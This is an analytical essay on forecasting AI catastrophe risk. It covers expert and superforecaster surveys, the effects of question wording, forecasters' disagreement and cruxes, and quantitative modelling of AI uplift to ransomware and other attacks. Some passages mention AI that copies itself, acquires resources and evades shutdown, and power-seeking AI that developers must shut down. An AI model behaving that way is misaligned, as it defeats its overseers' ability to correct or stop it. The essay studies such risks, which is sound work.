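Any choice of weights gives an answer between 2% and 10%. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecast that AI will probably be able to replace the best AI researchers in 2027 should give the rapid scenario a lot of weight, though that scenario also requires AI to match the best humans at physical work.

The table is approximate because the two medians can come from different experts, as with the superforecasters' medians for Carlsmith's premises. It would be better if each panellist weighted her own conditional forecasts and the institute took the median of the results.

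In an earlier wave of LEAP, the institute asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick each scenario as the closest match to reality. The average expert's answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. Using these percentages as the weights in the formula gives 5.3%, although they aren't probabilities of the scenarios.

Two forecasters could both answer 23% for the rapid scenario but have different probabilities in mind. One is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of her colleagues to pick "rapid". The other thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel will pick "rapid", and otherwise expects nobody to. The first gives the rapid scenario almost no chance of being the panel's most popular choice, and the second gives it 23%. Nobody can therefore infer the probabilities from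 the answers. The institute at first described the results as probabilities, then corrected its report after readers pointed out the problem.

### Why the gap between scenarios may not be an effect

The panel's estimate for 2100 is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow. Slowing AI down would remove four fifths of the risk only if the speed of progress causes the whole difference, and a conditional forecast can't establish this. A forecaster who learns that AI progressed rapidly can also infer other things about the world, for example that governments were probably racing each other.

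An invented case shows how far this can go. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a reckless race between great powers. AI progress is rapid in 90% of the worlds with a race and in 10% of the worlds without one. The chance of catastrophe is 11% with a race and 1% without, and the speed of AI makes no difference to either figure. Then

P(C|rapid) = 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10%,

P(C|slow) = 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%.

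These are exactly the panel's medians, in a world where slowing AI while leaving the race in place would achieve nothing.

In their written reasons, the real panellists, both optimists and pessimists, agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time for laws and society to adapt. So some of the fivefold difference is probably causal. To find out how much, the institute would have to ask about an intervention, for example how likely a catastrophe would be if a treaty slowed AI development and nothing else changed.

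### Smaller disasters, and why the threshold matters

The ninth wave also included a question about a much less severe outcome, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the public at 35%. Both experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happens, there is a 50% chance it happens by 2035, which implies an expert probability of roughly 31% by that year. Most expected the cause to be errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks.

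The 62% is consistent with the catastrophe figures, because killing 10% of humanity would take about 16 million times as many deaths as killing 50 people. A newspaper could report either the 62% or a catastrophe figure as the risk of an "AI disaster".

Another question in the same wave shows how much can depend on a question's exact wording. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the wave closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

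*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), a Delphi study published in June 2026, uses a threshold between those two. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing how the group responded. In late 2025, 272 experts completed three rounds, rating 24 kinds of AI risk over the years 2025 to 2030. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers chose a five-year period because it was near enough for grounded judgements but long enough to include risks that are still emerging.

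The experts thought that, without further action, 18 of the 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within the five years. With practical safety measures, they thought this was still true of five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and the University of Queensland (2026) adds a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A million deaths is about 0.012% of the world's population, or about 1/800 of the threshold used in the tournament and in LEAP.

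The 18 risks are hard to combine into one figure because the categories overlap. A single cyberattack could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and competition between companies. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% (1 − 0.9^18) with independent risks, but could be not much over 10% if the same few events accounted for all 18 figures.

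The upper end of that range is very hard to reconcile with LEAP. Its experts gave only a one-in-four chance that the first event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage would come by 2031, assuming one comes at all. Part of the difference is that the Delphi categories include slow harms such as unemployment, which LEAP's "event" would probably exclude. I suspect the format also matters, because nothing prompts someone who rates 24 risks one after another, each on a scale from minor to catastrophic, to consider the combined risk those ratings imply.

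### One question, three wordings, 2,778 researchers

In October 2023, Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran the largest survey with direct questions about extinction. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues and offered them payment to take part; 2,778 replied. Each respondent got one of three versions of the extinction question at random. In the table, "disaster" means human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species.

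| What the respondent estimated | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that future AI advances cause a disaster | 5% | 47% |
| The chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes a disaster | 10% | 51% |
| The chance that future AI advances cause a disaster within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

A disaster caused by losing control of AI is one kind of disaster caused by AI advances, so it can't be more likely than a disaster caused by AI advances in general. Yet its median estimate is twice as high. Similarly, forecasters rated a break between Washington and Moscow as more likely when the question included an invasion of Poland.

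The doubling also makes the difference in opinion look bigger than it is. People like round numbers, and many answered exactly 5% or exactly 10%. The median is 5% when 47% of a group answer 10% or more, and 10% when 51% do, so a difference of four percentage points in that share has doubled the median.

Wording had a larger effect elsewhere in the survey. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every *occupation*, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close together because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

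The tournament's organisers found the most extreme wording effect in a separate test on members of the public. Some people gave the chance of extinction as a percentage. Others first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's estimates were almost a million times lower. Nobody knows how much of the difference came from the examples and how much from the format, or whether experts would react the same way.

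Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that this doesn't undermine the survey's median of 5%. A researcher who believed the chance was one in a million, and felt obliged to type a whole number, would type 0 or 1. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or slightly higher figures, which one wouldn't expect if the 5% were a careless first reaction. I find this fairly convincing for the median, but a cheap experiment on AI researchers would be more convincing.

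### Who doesn't answer

About 85% of the researchers Grace's team contacted didn't take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk from AI. If many sceptics declined, the 5% figure is too high.

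Grace has decent evidence that this didn't happen on a large scale. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of the people who answered one question reached the end. The best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of very advanced AI. They had no obvious reason to join a survey to raise the alarm, and their median was also 5%. This rules out the theory that worried activists produced the result. It is weaker evidence about sceptics who stayed away, because their answers are missing from every subgroup.

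A larger survey, by a team at University College London, measured researchers' priorities, so we can learn almost nothing from it about probabilities. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how the team asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most. Only 3% named existential risks. This doesn't necessarily contradict Grace's survey, because a person can believe in a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about disinformation, which she sees every day. In Grace's survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The London survey also had a lower response rate, at 4%.

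Newer surveys of professionals share this limitation. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, only 35% of Grace's respondents said that slower progress would make them more optimistic. Opinion has probably shifted, though the questions differ. Support for a slowdown doesn't show how likely respondents think a catastrophe is, since someone may favour a slowdown because of a 2% risk or a 50% one.

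The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners and policymakers. Its paper *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% put the chance of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the level they would accept to keep America's lead in AI. This result can't be turned into a probability, because each respondent had a different level in mind.

### Groups that select themselves

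In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk polled attendees. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

That is five times the AI researchers' median, but the summit's question didn't mention AI, so it also covered nuclear war and every other cause. The respondents disagreed about "disempowerment" as well. One put the probability of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, but wasn't sure it would be bad. Another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped it.

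Selection probably matters more than either point, because people seldom make a career of preventing a disaster they consider very unlikely. One attendee complained that the organisers had also invited people partly because they shared a particular set of ideas, and had then sent round memos arguing for those ideas. The organisers accepted some of this but thought the influence was small. The 25% is useful evidence of what people in the field believe, including how much they disagree. But as an estimate of the risk, it leaves out people who found the same arguments weak and went to work on something else.

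An audience at Harvard shows self-selection even more clearly. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk there about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him in a conversation. They polled the audience before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) covers the 89 people, out of about 180, who answered both times.

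Kestin and Soares used the first of Grace's three wordings, for which AI researchers' median answer was 5%. Their audience's median was 50% before Soares began speaking. People who attend a talk with that title aren't a representative sample of the public. Kestin and Soares also told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which rules out one of the main reasons for hope. And respondents chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, whereas Grace's respondents typed a number.

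After the event, the median rose 20 points to 70% because it crossed from one range into the next. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer as before. Newcomers moved most, with nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raising their estimates and none lowering them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, but these numbers are too small to mean much.

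## Finding the step on which people disagree

Most of Kestin and Soares's audience kept their original estimates after hearing both sides. People who have split their estimates into steps can at least see which steps they disagree on. Because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together, logarithms can show how much each step contributes to the gap between two totals. Lifland and the superforecasters both gave probabilities for Carlsmith's premises. On a log scale, premise 5 (the power-seeking grows until humans lose control) accounts for 56% of the gap between their products, premise 4 for 26% and premise 6 for 17%.

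This calculation shows where the numbers differ but not why. A forecaster might give premise 5 a 5% chance because of her beliefs about AI systems or governments. Or she might distrust all forecasts of upheaval and give a low number to whichever step involves it. Evidence about that step should change her mind in the first case but might have little effect in the second.

### Eight weeks of discussion

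*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt to find out what would change people's minds. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, from participants in its 2022 tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and explained their reasons well. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the organisers expected to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them.

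In April and May 2023 the two groups argued on a forum and in about 35 moderated one-hour video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined narrowly as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Disempowerment that most people survive didn't count.

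The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of that small convergence came from the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously, or probably would.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the gap, since each group could summarise the other's best arguments fairly accurately. The strict definition doesn't explain the gap either, because the medians were still 1% and 32% when the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years.

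### How much an answer is worth

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. To compare cruxes, we need a measure of how much someone expects to learn from each answer.

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and the chance of a certain warning sign by 2030 at 20%. If the sign appears, she will raise her estimate of the risk to 30%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 5%. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

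Her average shift is zero, because a 20% chance of going up 20 points cancels an 80% chance of going down 5. It has to be zero, since anyone who expects to be more worried later should be more worried now. One sceptic realised this during the study. They saw perhaps a 50% chance of changing their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards, so they decided to raise it tenfold straight away.

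The average *size* of the shift isn't zero. Here it is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic version, because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. If an estimate moves from p to q, the information gained is

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1−q) log((1−q)/(1−p)).

With U for the catastrophe and C for the warning sign, the value of the question is

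P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U)).

They then divide this by the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The warning sign in the example scores about 14%. The study's real questions scored much lower. The best 2030 question for the concerned group scored 2.4% for its median member, and the best for the sceptics scored 1.2%. When each person could choose their own best question, the median was about 5% for the concerned group and 10% for the sceptics.

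### What would move each side

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the participants made forecasts on 37 questions. The table gives the median forecasts for six of these questions. For comparison, the groups' starting estimates of the risk were 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
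|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Experts agree on a solution in principle to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
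| The US requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 21% | 10% | 0.1% |

The most informative question for each group was whether people who already think as they do would change their minds. This needn't be deference, since a careful person who shares your outlook and becomes worried has probably seen something that would worry you too. But the median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate at all if the alignment researchers changed their minds, so learning whether those researchers had done so would be expected to widen the gap between the groups by about 10%.

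The first question in the table narrowed the disagreement most. The study measures the effect on a pair of participants, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, the concerned participant rises to 30.5%, the sceptic barely moves, and the gap grows to 30 points. If they don't, the concerned participant drops to 19.4% and the gap shrinks to 19 points. The sceptic gives the finding a 15% chance and the concerned participant gives it 31.5%. At a compromise probability of 22%, the expected gap is 21.7 points, compared with 22.7 now. The question would therefore be expected to remove only about 5% of the disagreement, even though it was one of the best that 22 people could find in two months.

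Even this reduction depends on using the compromise figure. If we instead use the concerned participant's own figure of 31.5%, the two possible estimates average 22.9%, which is that participant's current estimate, so the expected gap doesn't shrink.

Some of the weakness arises because low estimates have little room to rise. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance that their estimate will ever go above 1%. The years to 2030 are also a small part of the period to 2100, and better questions may exist.

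### Conditional trees

The institute looked for better ones by interviewing experts. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 21 experts and three superforecasters how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and then which early events would change their estimate. A typical interview followed one path of events through three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070, with each event conditional on the ones before. The result is a small Bayesian network that an expert can learn to use in about ten minutes.

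The team turned the interview answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters who had taken part in the eight-week study rated them quickly, then spent longer on the most promising. Eleven concerned experts also rated some of those. Among questions whose answers will be known by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions from forecasting websites.

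Both groups gave the top score for 2030 to the same event, in which AI systems stop large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money. But most of the superforecasters' score came from one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance and said it would raise the risk from 0.1% to 10%. The groups were so small that none of the differences between questions was statistically significant. Still, the superforecasters tended to favour questions about concrete harm, while the experts put more weight on whether anyone had aligned advanced AI.

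Seven of the superforecasters also considered four events together: the one above, cheap pathogens capable of causing extinction, developers having to shut down a power-seeking AI, and AI unintentionally killing over a million people without an effective response. If all four happened, their average estimate would rise 10.7-fold, from 0.94% to about 10%. That is still below the experts' average of 17% before any of the events.

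### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Most AI researchers have never spent 80 hours on this debate, and some may be sceptical because they haven't come across the arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 responded. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

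Their answers formed two clusters. People who saw future AI as a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that we can always turn it off and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the other cluster expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. Even so, 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

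The least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety. Some 63% of the sample had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. (The survey's abstract says that just 21% had heard of it, which doesn't fit the table.)

Field suggests that better explanations of the basic concepts would help. They might, but the correlation is weak evidence for this, because safety researchers learn the vocabulary at work and people who find the arguments convincing are more likely to read further. The sceptics in the eight-week study did learn the arguments, and their median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points. Unfamiliarity can't explain their scepticism, though it could explain some of the scepticism among machine learning researchers.

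### What has happened since 2023

Most of the questions run until 2030. Before then, they can resolve only as "yes", so the early results are a sample biased toward "yes".

One question was whether AI would be responsible for solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or the Collatz conjecture. The concerned group gave this a 10% chance and the sceptics 20%. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November 2026 appears to settle the question, although a panel makes the formal decision. Neither group expected the answer to change its view of the risk much, so it can't be used to test whether people change their minds as they predicted.

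A more useful question from the conditional trees is whether AI systems will autonomously buy more than $1 million of goods and services a year by 2030. OpenAI's Dots already make purchases for subscribers, and $1 million a year is less than $20,000 a week, so this has probably happened, subject to the question's detailed criteria. Four experts had said, on average, that it would multiply their estimates by 1.6, while the superforecasters expected no change. Asking the same people again would be an easy way to test whether their estimates changed as they predicted.

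The question about dangerous abilities is harder to judge. METR, the evaluator it names, has reported on the Hugging Face break-in, but that isn't the same as finding that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Christiano, one of the five alignment researchers, sounded more worried in November 2026 than in 2023.

Neither study shows that views moved as predicted. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking this from 2030, and Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast the main question together with four of the indicators, which would give a later study something to compare. The signs so far are discouraging:

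- Concerned participants often said that particular policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet some lowered them substantially because of political attention to AI. One went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason.
- When they spent ten minutes on a question about two escalating AI disasters, the concerned group's median risk if those disasters happened was 37%. After about an hour on the same question it was 17%, below their starting estimate.
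- Two superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates between July 2023 and early 2024, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%. Events in those months may have caused this, or just the exercise of thinking through the scenarios.

### Particular steps or a general outlook

There is good evidence that the two sides disagree about particular steps. The sceptics and the concerned group gave similar chances, 90% and 88%, that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen next. The sceptics thought that AI might lack robots, that companies might be slow to use it, and that killing people in remote places would be hard. Their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

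The sceptics and the concerned group nearly agree about the risk over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make life very bad for most people in that time. Much of their disagreement about the risk by 2100 is therefore about how soon such an outcome might happen.

But the sceptics expected less change of almost every kind. Their median was lower than the concerned group's on 30 of the 37 questions and higher on only four. The 30 include welcome events, such as a US rule on testing AI, and a war between major powers, which needn't involve AI. This pattern is hard to explain if the groups differ only about whether AI systems will be dangerous. It doesn't prove that they differ in general outlook, because someone who expects AI to transform the world might expect more wars and more regulation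 as a result.

The two groups also reasoned differently. Sceptics relied on how fast the world usually changes and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while concerned participants thought past rates of change were a poor guide to something as new as AI. The essay *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* argues that people often disagree because they see the world differently, in which case they may not divide the problem into the same steps. One sceptic's answers to Carlsmith's premises multiplied to about a hundredth of that person's direct estimate. The sceptic hadn't calculated the direct estimate from the steps, and had rounded it up because they were uncertain about the distant future and disliked forecasting 0%.

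Differences in general outlook probably explain most of the disagreement that remained after eight weeks of argument. A skeptical outlook needn't lower the probability of every step equally. The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises accepted the first three, which mostly extend existing trends, but gave very low odds to the fifth, which has no precedent. Decomposition correctly locates the disagreement at premise 5, but evidence about AI alone may not resolve it.

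Rosenberg and colleagues suggest repeating the exercise on another subject that divides people as sharply. If the same sceptics again gave lower odds to dramatic change, that would suggest their general outlook explains the disagreement. Otherwise, the cause would more likely be something they believe about AI.

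## Modelling one route to harm with data: cyberattacks and pathogens

Criminals were using a few of the routes by which AI could do harm before they had AI, so records exist for those routes. People with very different outlooks can agree on facts such as roughly how much ransomware gangs collected last year. Risk engineers therefore model one threat at a time. They estimate how much harm it does without AI, and then the uplift, which is how much access to an AI system raises someone's chance of causing harm.

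AI companies mostly stop before estimating harm. They test what an AI system can do and add safeguards once it reaches a certain level of ability. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that a test score is only an input to a risk model. A system that solves 60% of the tasks in a hacking test might lead to billions of dollars of theft or to almost none, depending on how many criminals use it and how well their targets defend themselves.

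### SaferAI's six steps

Touzet and most of her co-authors work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. In December 2025 the team published a procedure for getting from test scores to estimates of harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. Combining every type of attacker, target and method gives 560 possibilities for cyberattacks, so the modellers keep a few that are common, realistic and likely to change with AI.
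2. Split each scenario into parameters that an expert can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI, starting from base rates (how often such events have happened) and past cases.
4. Choose indicators of what AI can do. These are mostly benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and they must be hard enough that the best systems still fail many of the tasks.
5. Map the indicators to the parameters. The modellers pick about five tasks of increasing difficulty and ask experts what each parameter would be if that task were the hardest one AI could reliably solve.
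6. Combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation.

For deliberate attacks, the equation is

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success.

Here is an invented example:

| Parameter | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 50 | 80 | 1.6 |
| Probability of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
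| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 |
| Expected damage per year | $10m | $48m | 4.8 |

No parameter rises by more than 60%, but the damage is nearly five times as high. On a log scale, attempts and the success rate each account for 30% of the increase, the number of attackers for 26% and the damage per success for 14%. A defender can use these shares to decide what to work on first.

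The probability of success can itself be split into steps, such as getting into a network and finding the valuable files. Smaller steps are easier to estimate, but the modeller then has to specify how the attackers carry out each one, and will miss some methods. Experts may also have different methods in mind for different steps, in which case the product of their estimates doesn't describe any real attack. Murray and colleagues therefore leave a step whole if they have data on how often it succeeds but not on its parts.

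Each run of the simulation takes all its values from one expert's answers. This avoids the main fault in Froolow's simulation, which mixed the answers of optimists and pessimists. But this one still varies each expert's parameters independently, although more people will probably attempt an attack if it is more likely to work. As with linked steps in a chain, treating the number of attempts and the chance of success as independent makes the expected damage too low.

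### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It measured AI ability with two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench uses puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to find.

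One scenario concerns ransomware gangs of about ten professionals who attack small and medium-sized companies. The estimate without AI was 10 gangs, 200 attacks per gang per year, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

The researchers then checked whether the result was plausible. It implies that each gang collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. If everyone in the trade earned at the same rate, the worldwide total would be about $600 million, compared with the $813 million that victims reportedly paid in 2024. This check is useful, and no similar one is possible for Carlsmith's premises, but it tests only the product of the inputs. Half as many attacks with twice the success rate would give the same total.

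Estimating uplift took much more work. For the ransomware scenario, each expert had to make 50 estimates, covering ten parameters at five levels of AI ability. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary security experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

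With the best AI of October 2025, expected damage was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most for amateur phishing. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. AI has improved a lot since October 2025, so these higher estimates may now be closer to the truth. None of the four parameters was the main cause of the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts was not the largest cause in any of them.

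In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the expected damage fell. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI of the time would hinder a skilled attacker. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the very expensive outcomes and lowered the mean. The change in the ranges is a flaw in the procedure and doesn't reflect how useful AI is to attackers.

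The simulated experts' estimates for the small-company ransomware scenario show how uncertain the results are. The table gives the most common simulated value, followed by the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile:

| | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attacks per gang per year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Probability of success | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
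| Damage per year | $103m ($9m to $1.7bn) | $196m ($30m to $2.9bn) |

The $103 million and the earlier $102 million are different kinds of estimate, so their closeness doesn't show that AI made no difference. The $102 million is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution. A few runs with enormous losses pull the mean of that distribution well above its peak. Murray and colleagues compare means with means.

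The human experts expected much more uplift in this scenario than the simulated experts did, with an estimated increase in total damage that was in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups nearly agreed on probabilities, differing by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower. If the same is true of the eight scenarios that no human panel assessed, the results for those scenarios are too low. The human answers also had problems. One expert gave a value with AI that was a third of the value without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting figure.

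Other simplifications push the results up. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can use an AI system without safeguards, and that defenders don't improve their methods in response. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and consider the comparisons between scenarios more useful.

The model makes testable predictions. The team expects ransomware attacks per gang to rise substantially once AI can solve all of BountyBench, enough for security companies to notice. If attacks don't increase, at least one of the estimates is probably wrong, and the researchers can look for it. The test will be imperfect because defenders and AI systems will keep changing, but few estimates of P(doom) can be tested at all.

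### Wide bands instead of single numbers

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, think that single probabilities are too precise for a technology with so little history. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, they ask assessors to place the likelihood and severity of each harm in bands that span orders of magnitude. Nuclear engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment using fault trees and event trees.

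Their assessor starts from the AI system itself, going through its abilities, its specialist knowledge and the tools it can use, and asks what harm each could lead to. This covers more ground than a list of familiar threats, but it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. The assessor records the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate, and a workbook combines the estimates into a report card for the system. Murray and colleagues quote the formula for likelihood:

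P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse).

Suppose an assessor puts the first factor between 10% and 100%, the second between 1% and 10%, and the third between 0.1% and 1%. The product lies between 0.0001% and 0.1%, so three tenfold bands produce a thousandfold range. If a regulator's limit for this scenario is 0.01%, the assessment can't show whether the system meets it. Simulation narrows the range somewhat, because all three factors are unlikely to be at the same end of their bands. If the factors are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its band on a log scale, the middle 90% of results span a factor of about 46.

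The bands aren't really less precise than SaferAI's numbers. In the ransomware table, the high estimate of damage with the AI of 2025 is about 200 times the low one. The main difference is that a band always shows its uncertainty, while people can quote a single figure such as $103 million without its range. SaferAI's longer chain is more useful for choosing safeguards, because it shows which step of an attack a measure would block. A chain with only three factors puts every defence against an attack in progress under "harm, given misuse".

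Wisakanto and colleagues also explain why fault trees don't transfer easily from reactors to AI. An engineer can list the parts of a power grid and use their failure rates to calculate how often the whole grid will fail. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts like this, and an AI system may fail in ways that aren't on anyone's diagram. Although a test can show that a system is able to do something, a system that fails the test may still have that ability.

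### Pricing disasters that have never happened

All these methods need a list of scenarios, and the list will be short if people include only what they have already seen. People assume that the worst event on record is the worst that could happen, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to lengthen the list. It sorts possible disasters into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. The aim is to imagine disasters in the third group before they happen.

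They take the idea from terrorism insurance. The US government gives insurers a detailed story about an attack that has never taken place, such as a radioactive car bomb in central Atlanta, and asks how much they would have to pay out. Carpenter and colleagues would do the same for AI, in a repeating cycle:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe.
2. Insurance underwriters, working separately from the writers, estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do.
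3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for the kinds of event that have really happened.
4. The agency combines all the estimates into a new figure for the total risk.
5. It publishes the story and the new figure.
6. It writes another story, and the cycle begins again.

The underlying model is standard in insurance. Events of each type occur randomly at some average rate, and each causes a loss of random size, so the expected loss per year is the rate times the average loss. In an invented example, two ordinary incidents a year at $50 million each cost $100 million, and an imagined disaster with a 0.1% chance per year and a cost of $500 billion adds $500 million to the expected annual loss. An analyst who counted only past events would miss five sixths of the total.

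The terrorism precedent supports only half of the proposal. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers estimate the size of the loss from property values and the number of workers nearby, but they don't estimate how likely the attack is, which is the harder question for AI. Using stories about AI disasters may also inflate estimates, since vivid stories and long lists of causes both tended to raise people's estimates in the experiments on unpacking. Carpenter and colleagues hope that the exercise will also restrain pessimists, since a story with many specific details should get a low probability. For that to work, underwriters would have to keep a story's vividness from raising their estimates, and make sure that two stories don't cover the same disaster.

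### AI and human-caused epidemics

Pathogen attacks are harder to model than ransomware attacks because so few have happened. For a rare disaster, the useful result is the probability of at least one success in a year. If people make ten independent attempts in a year, each with a 0.03% chance of success, that probability is about 0.3%.

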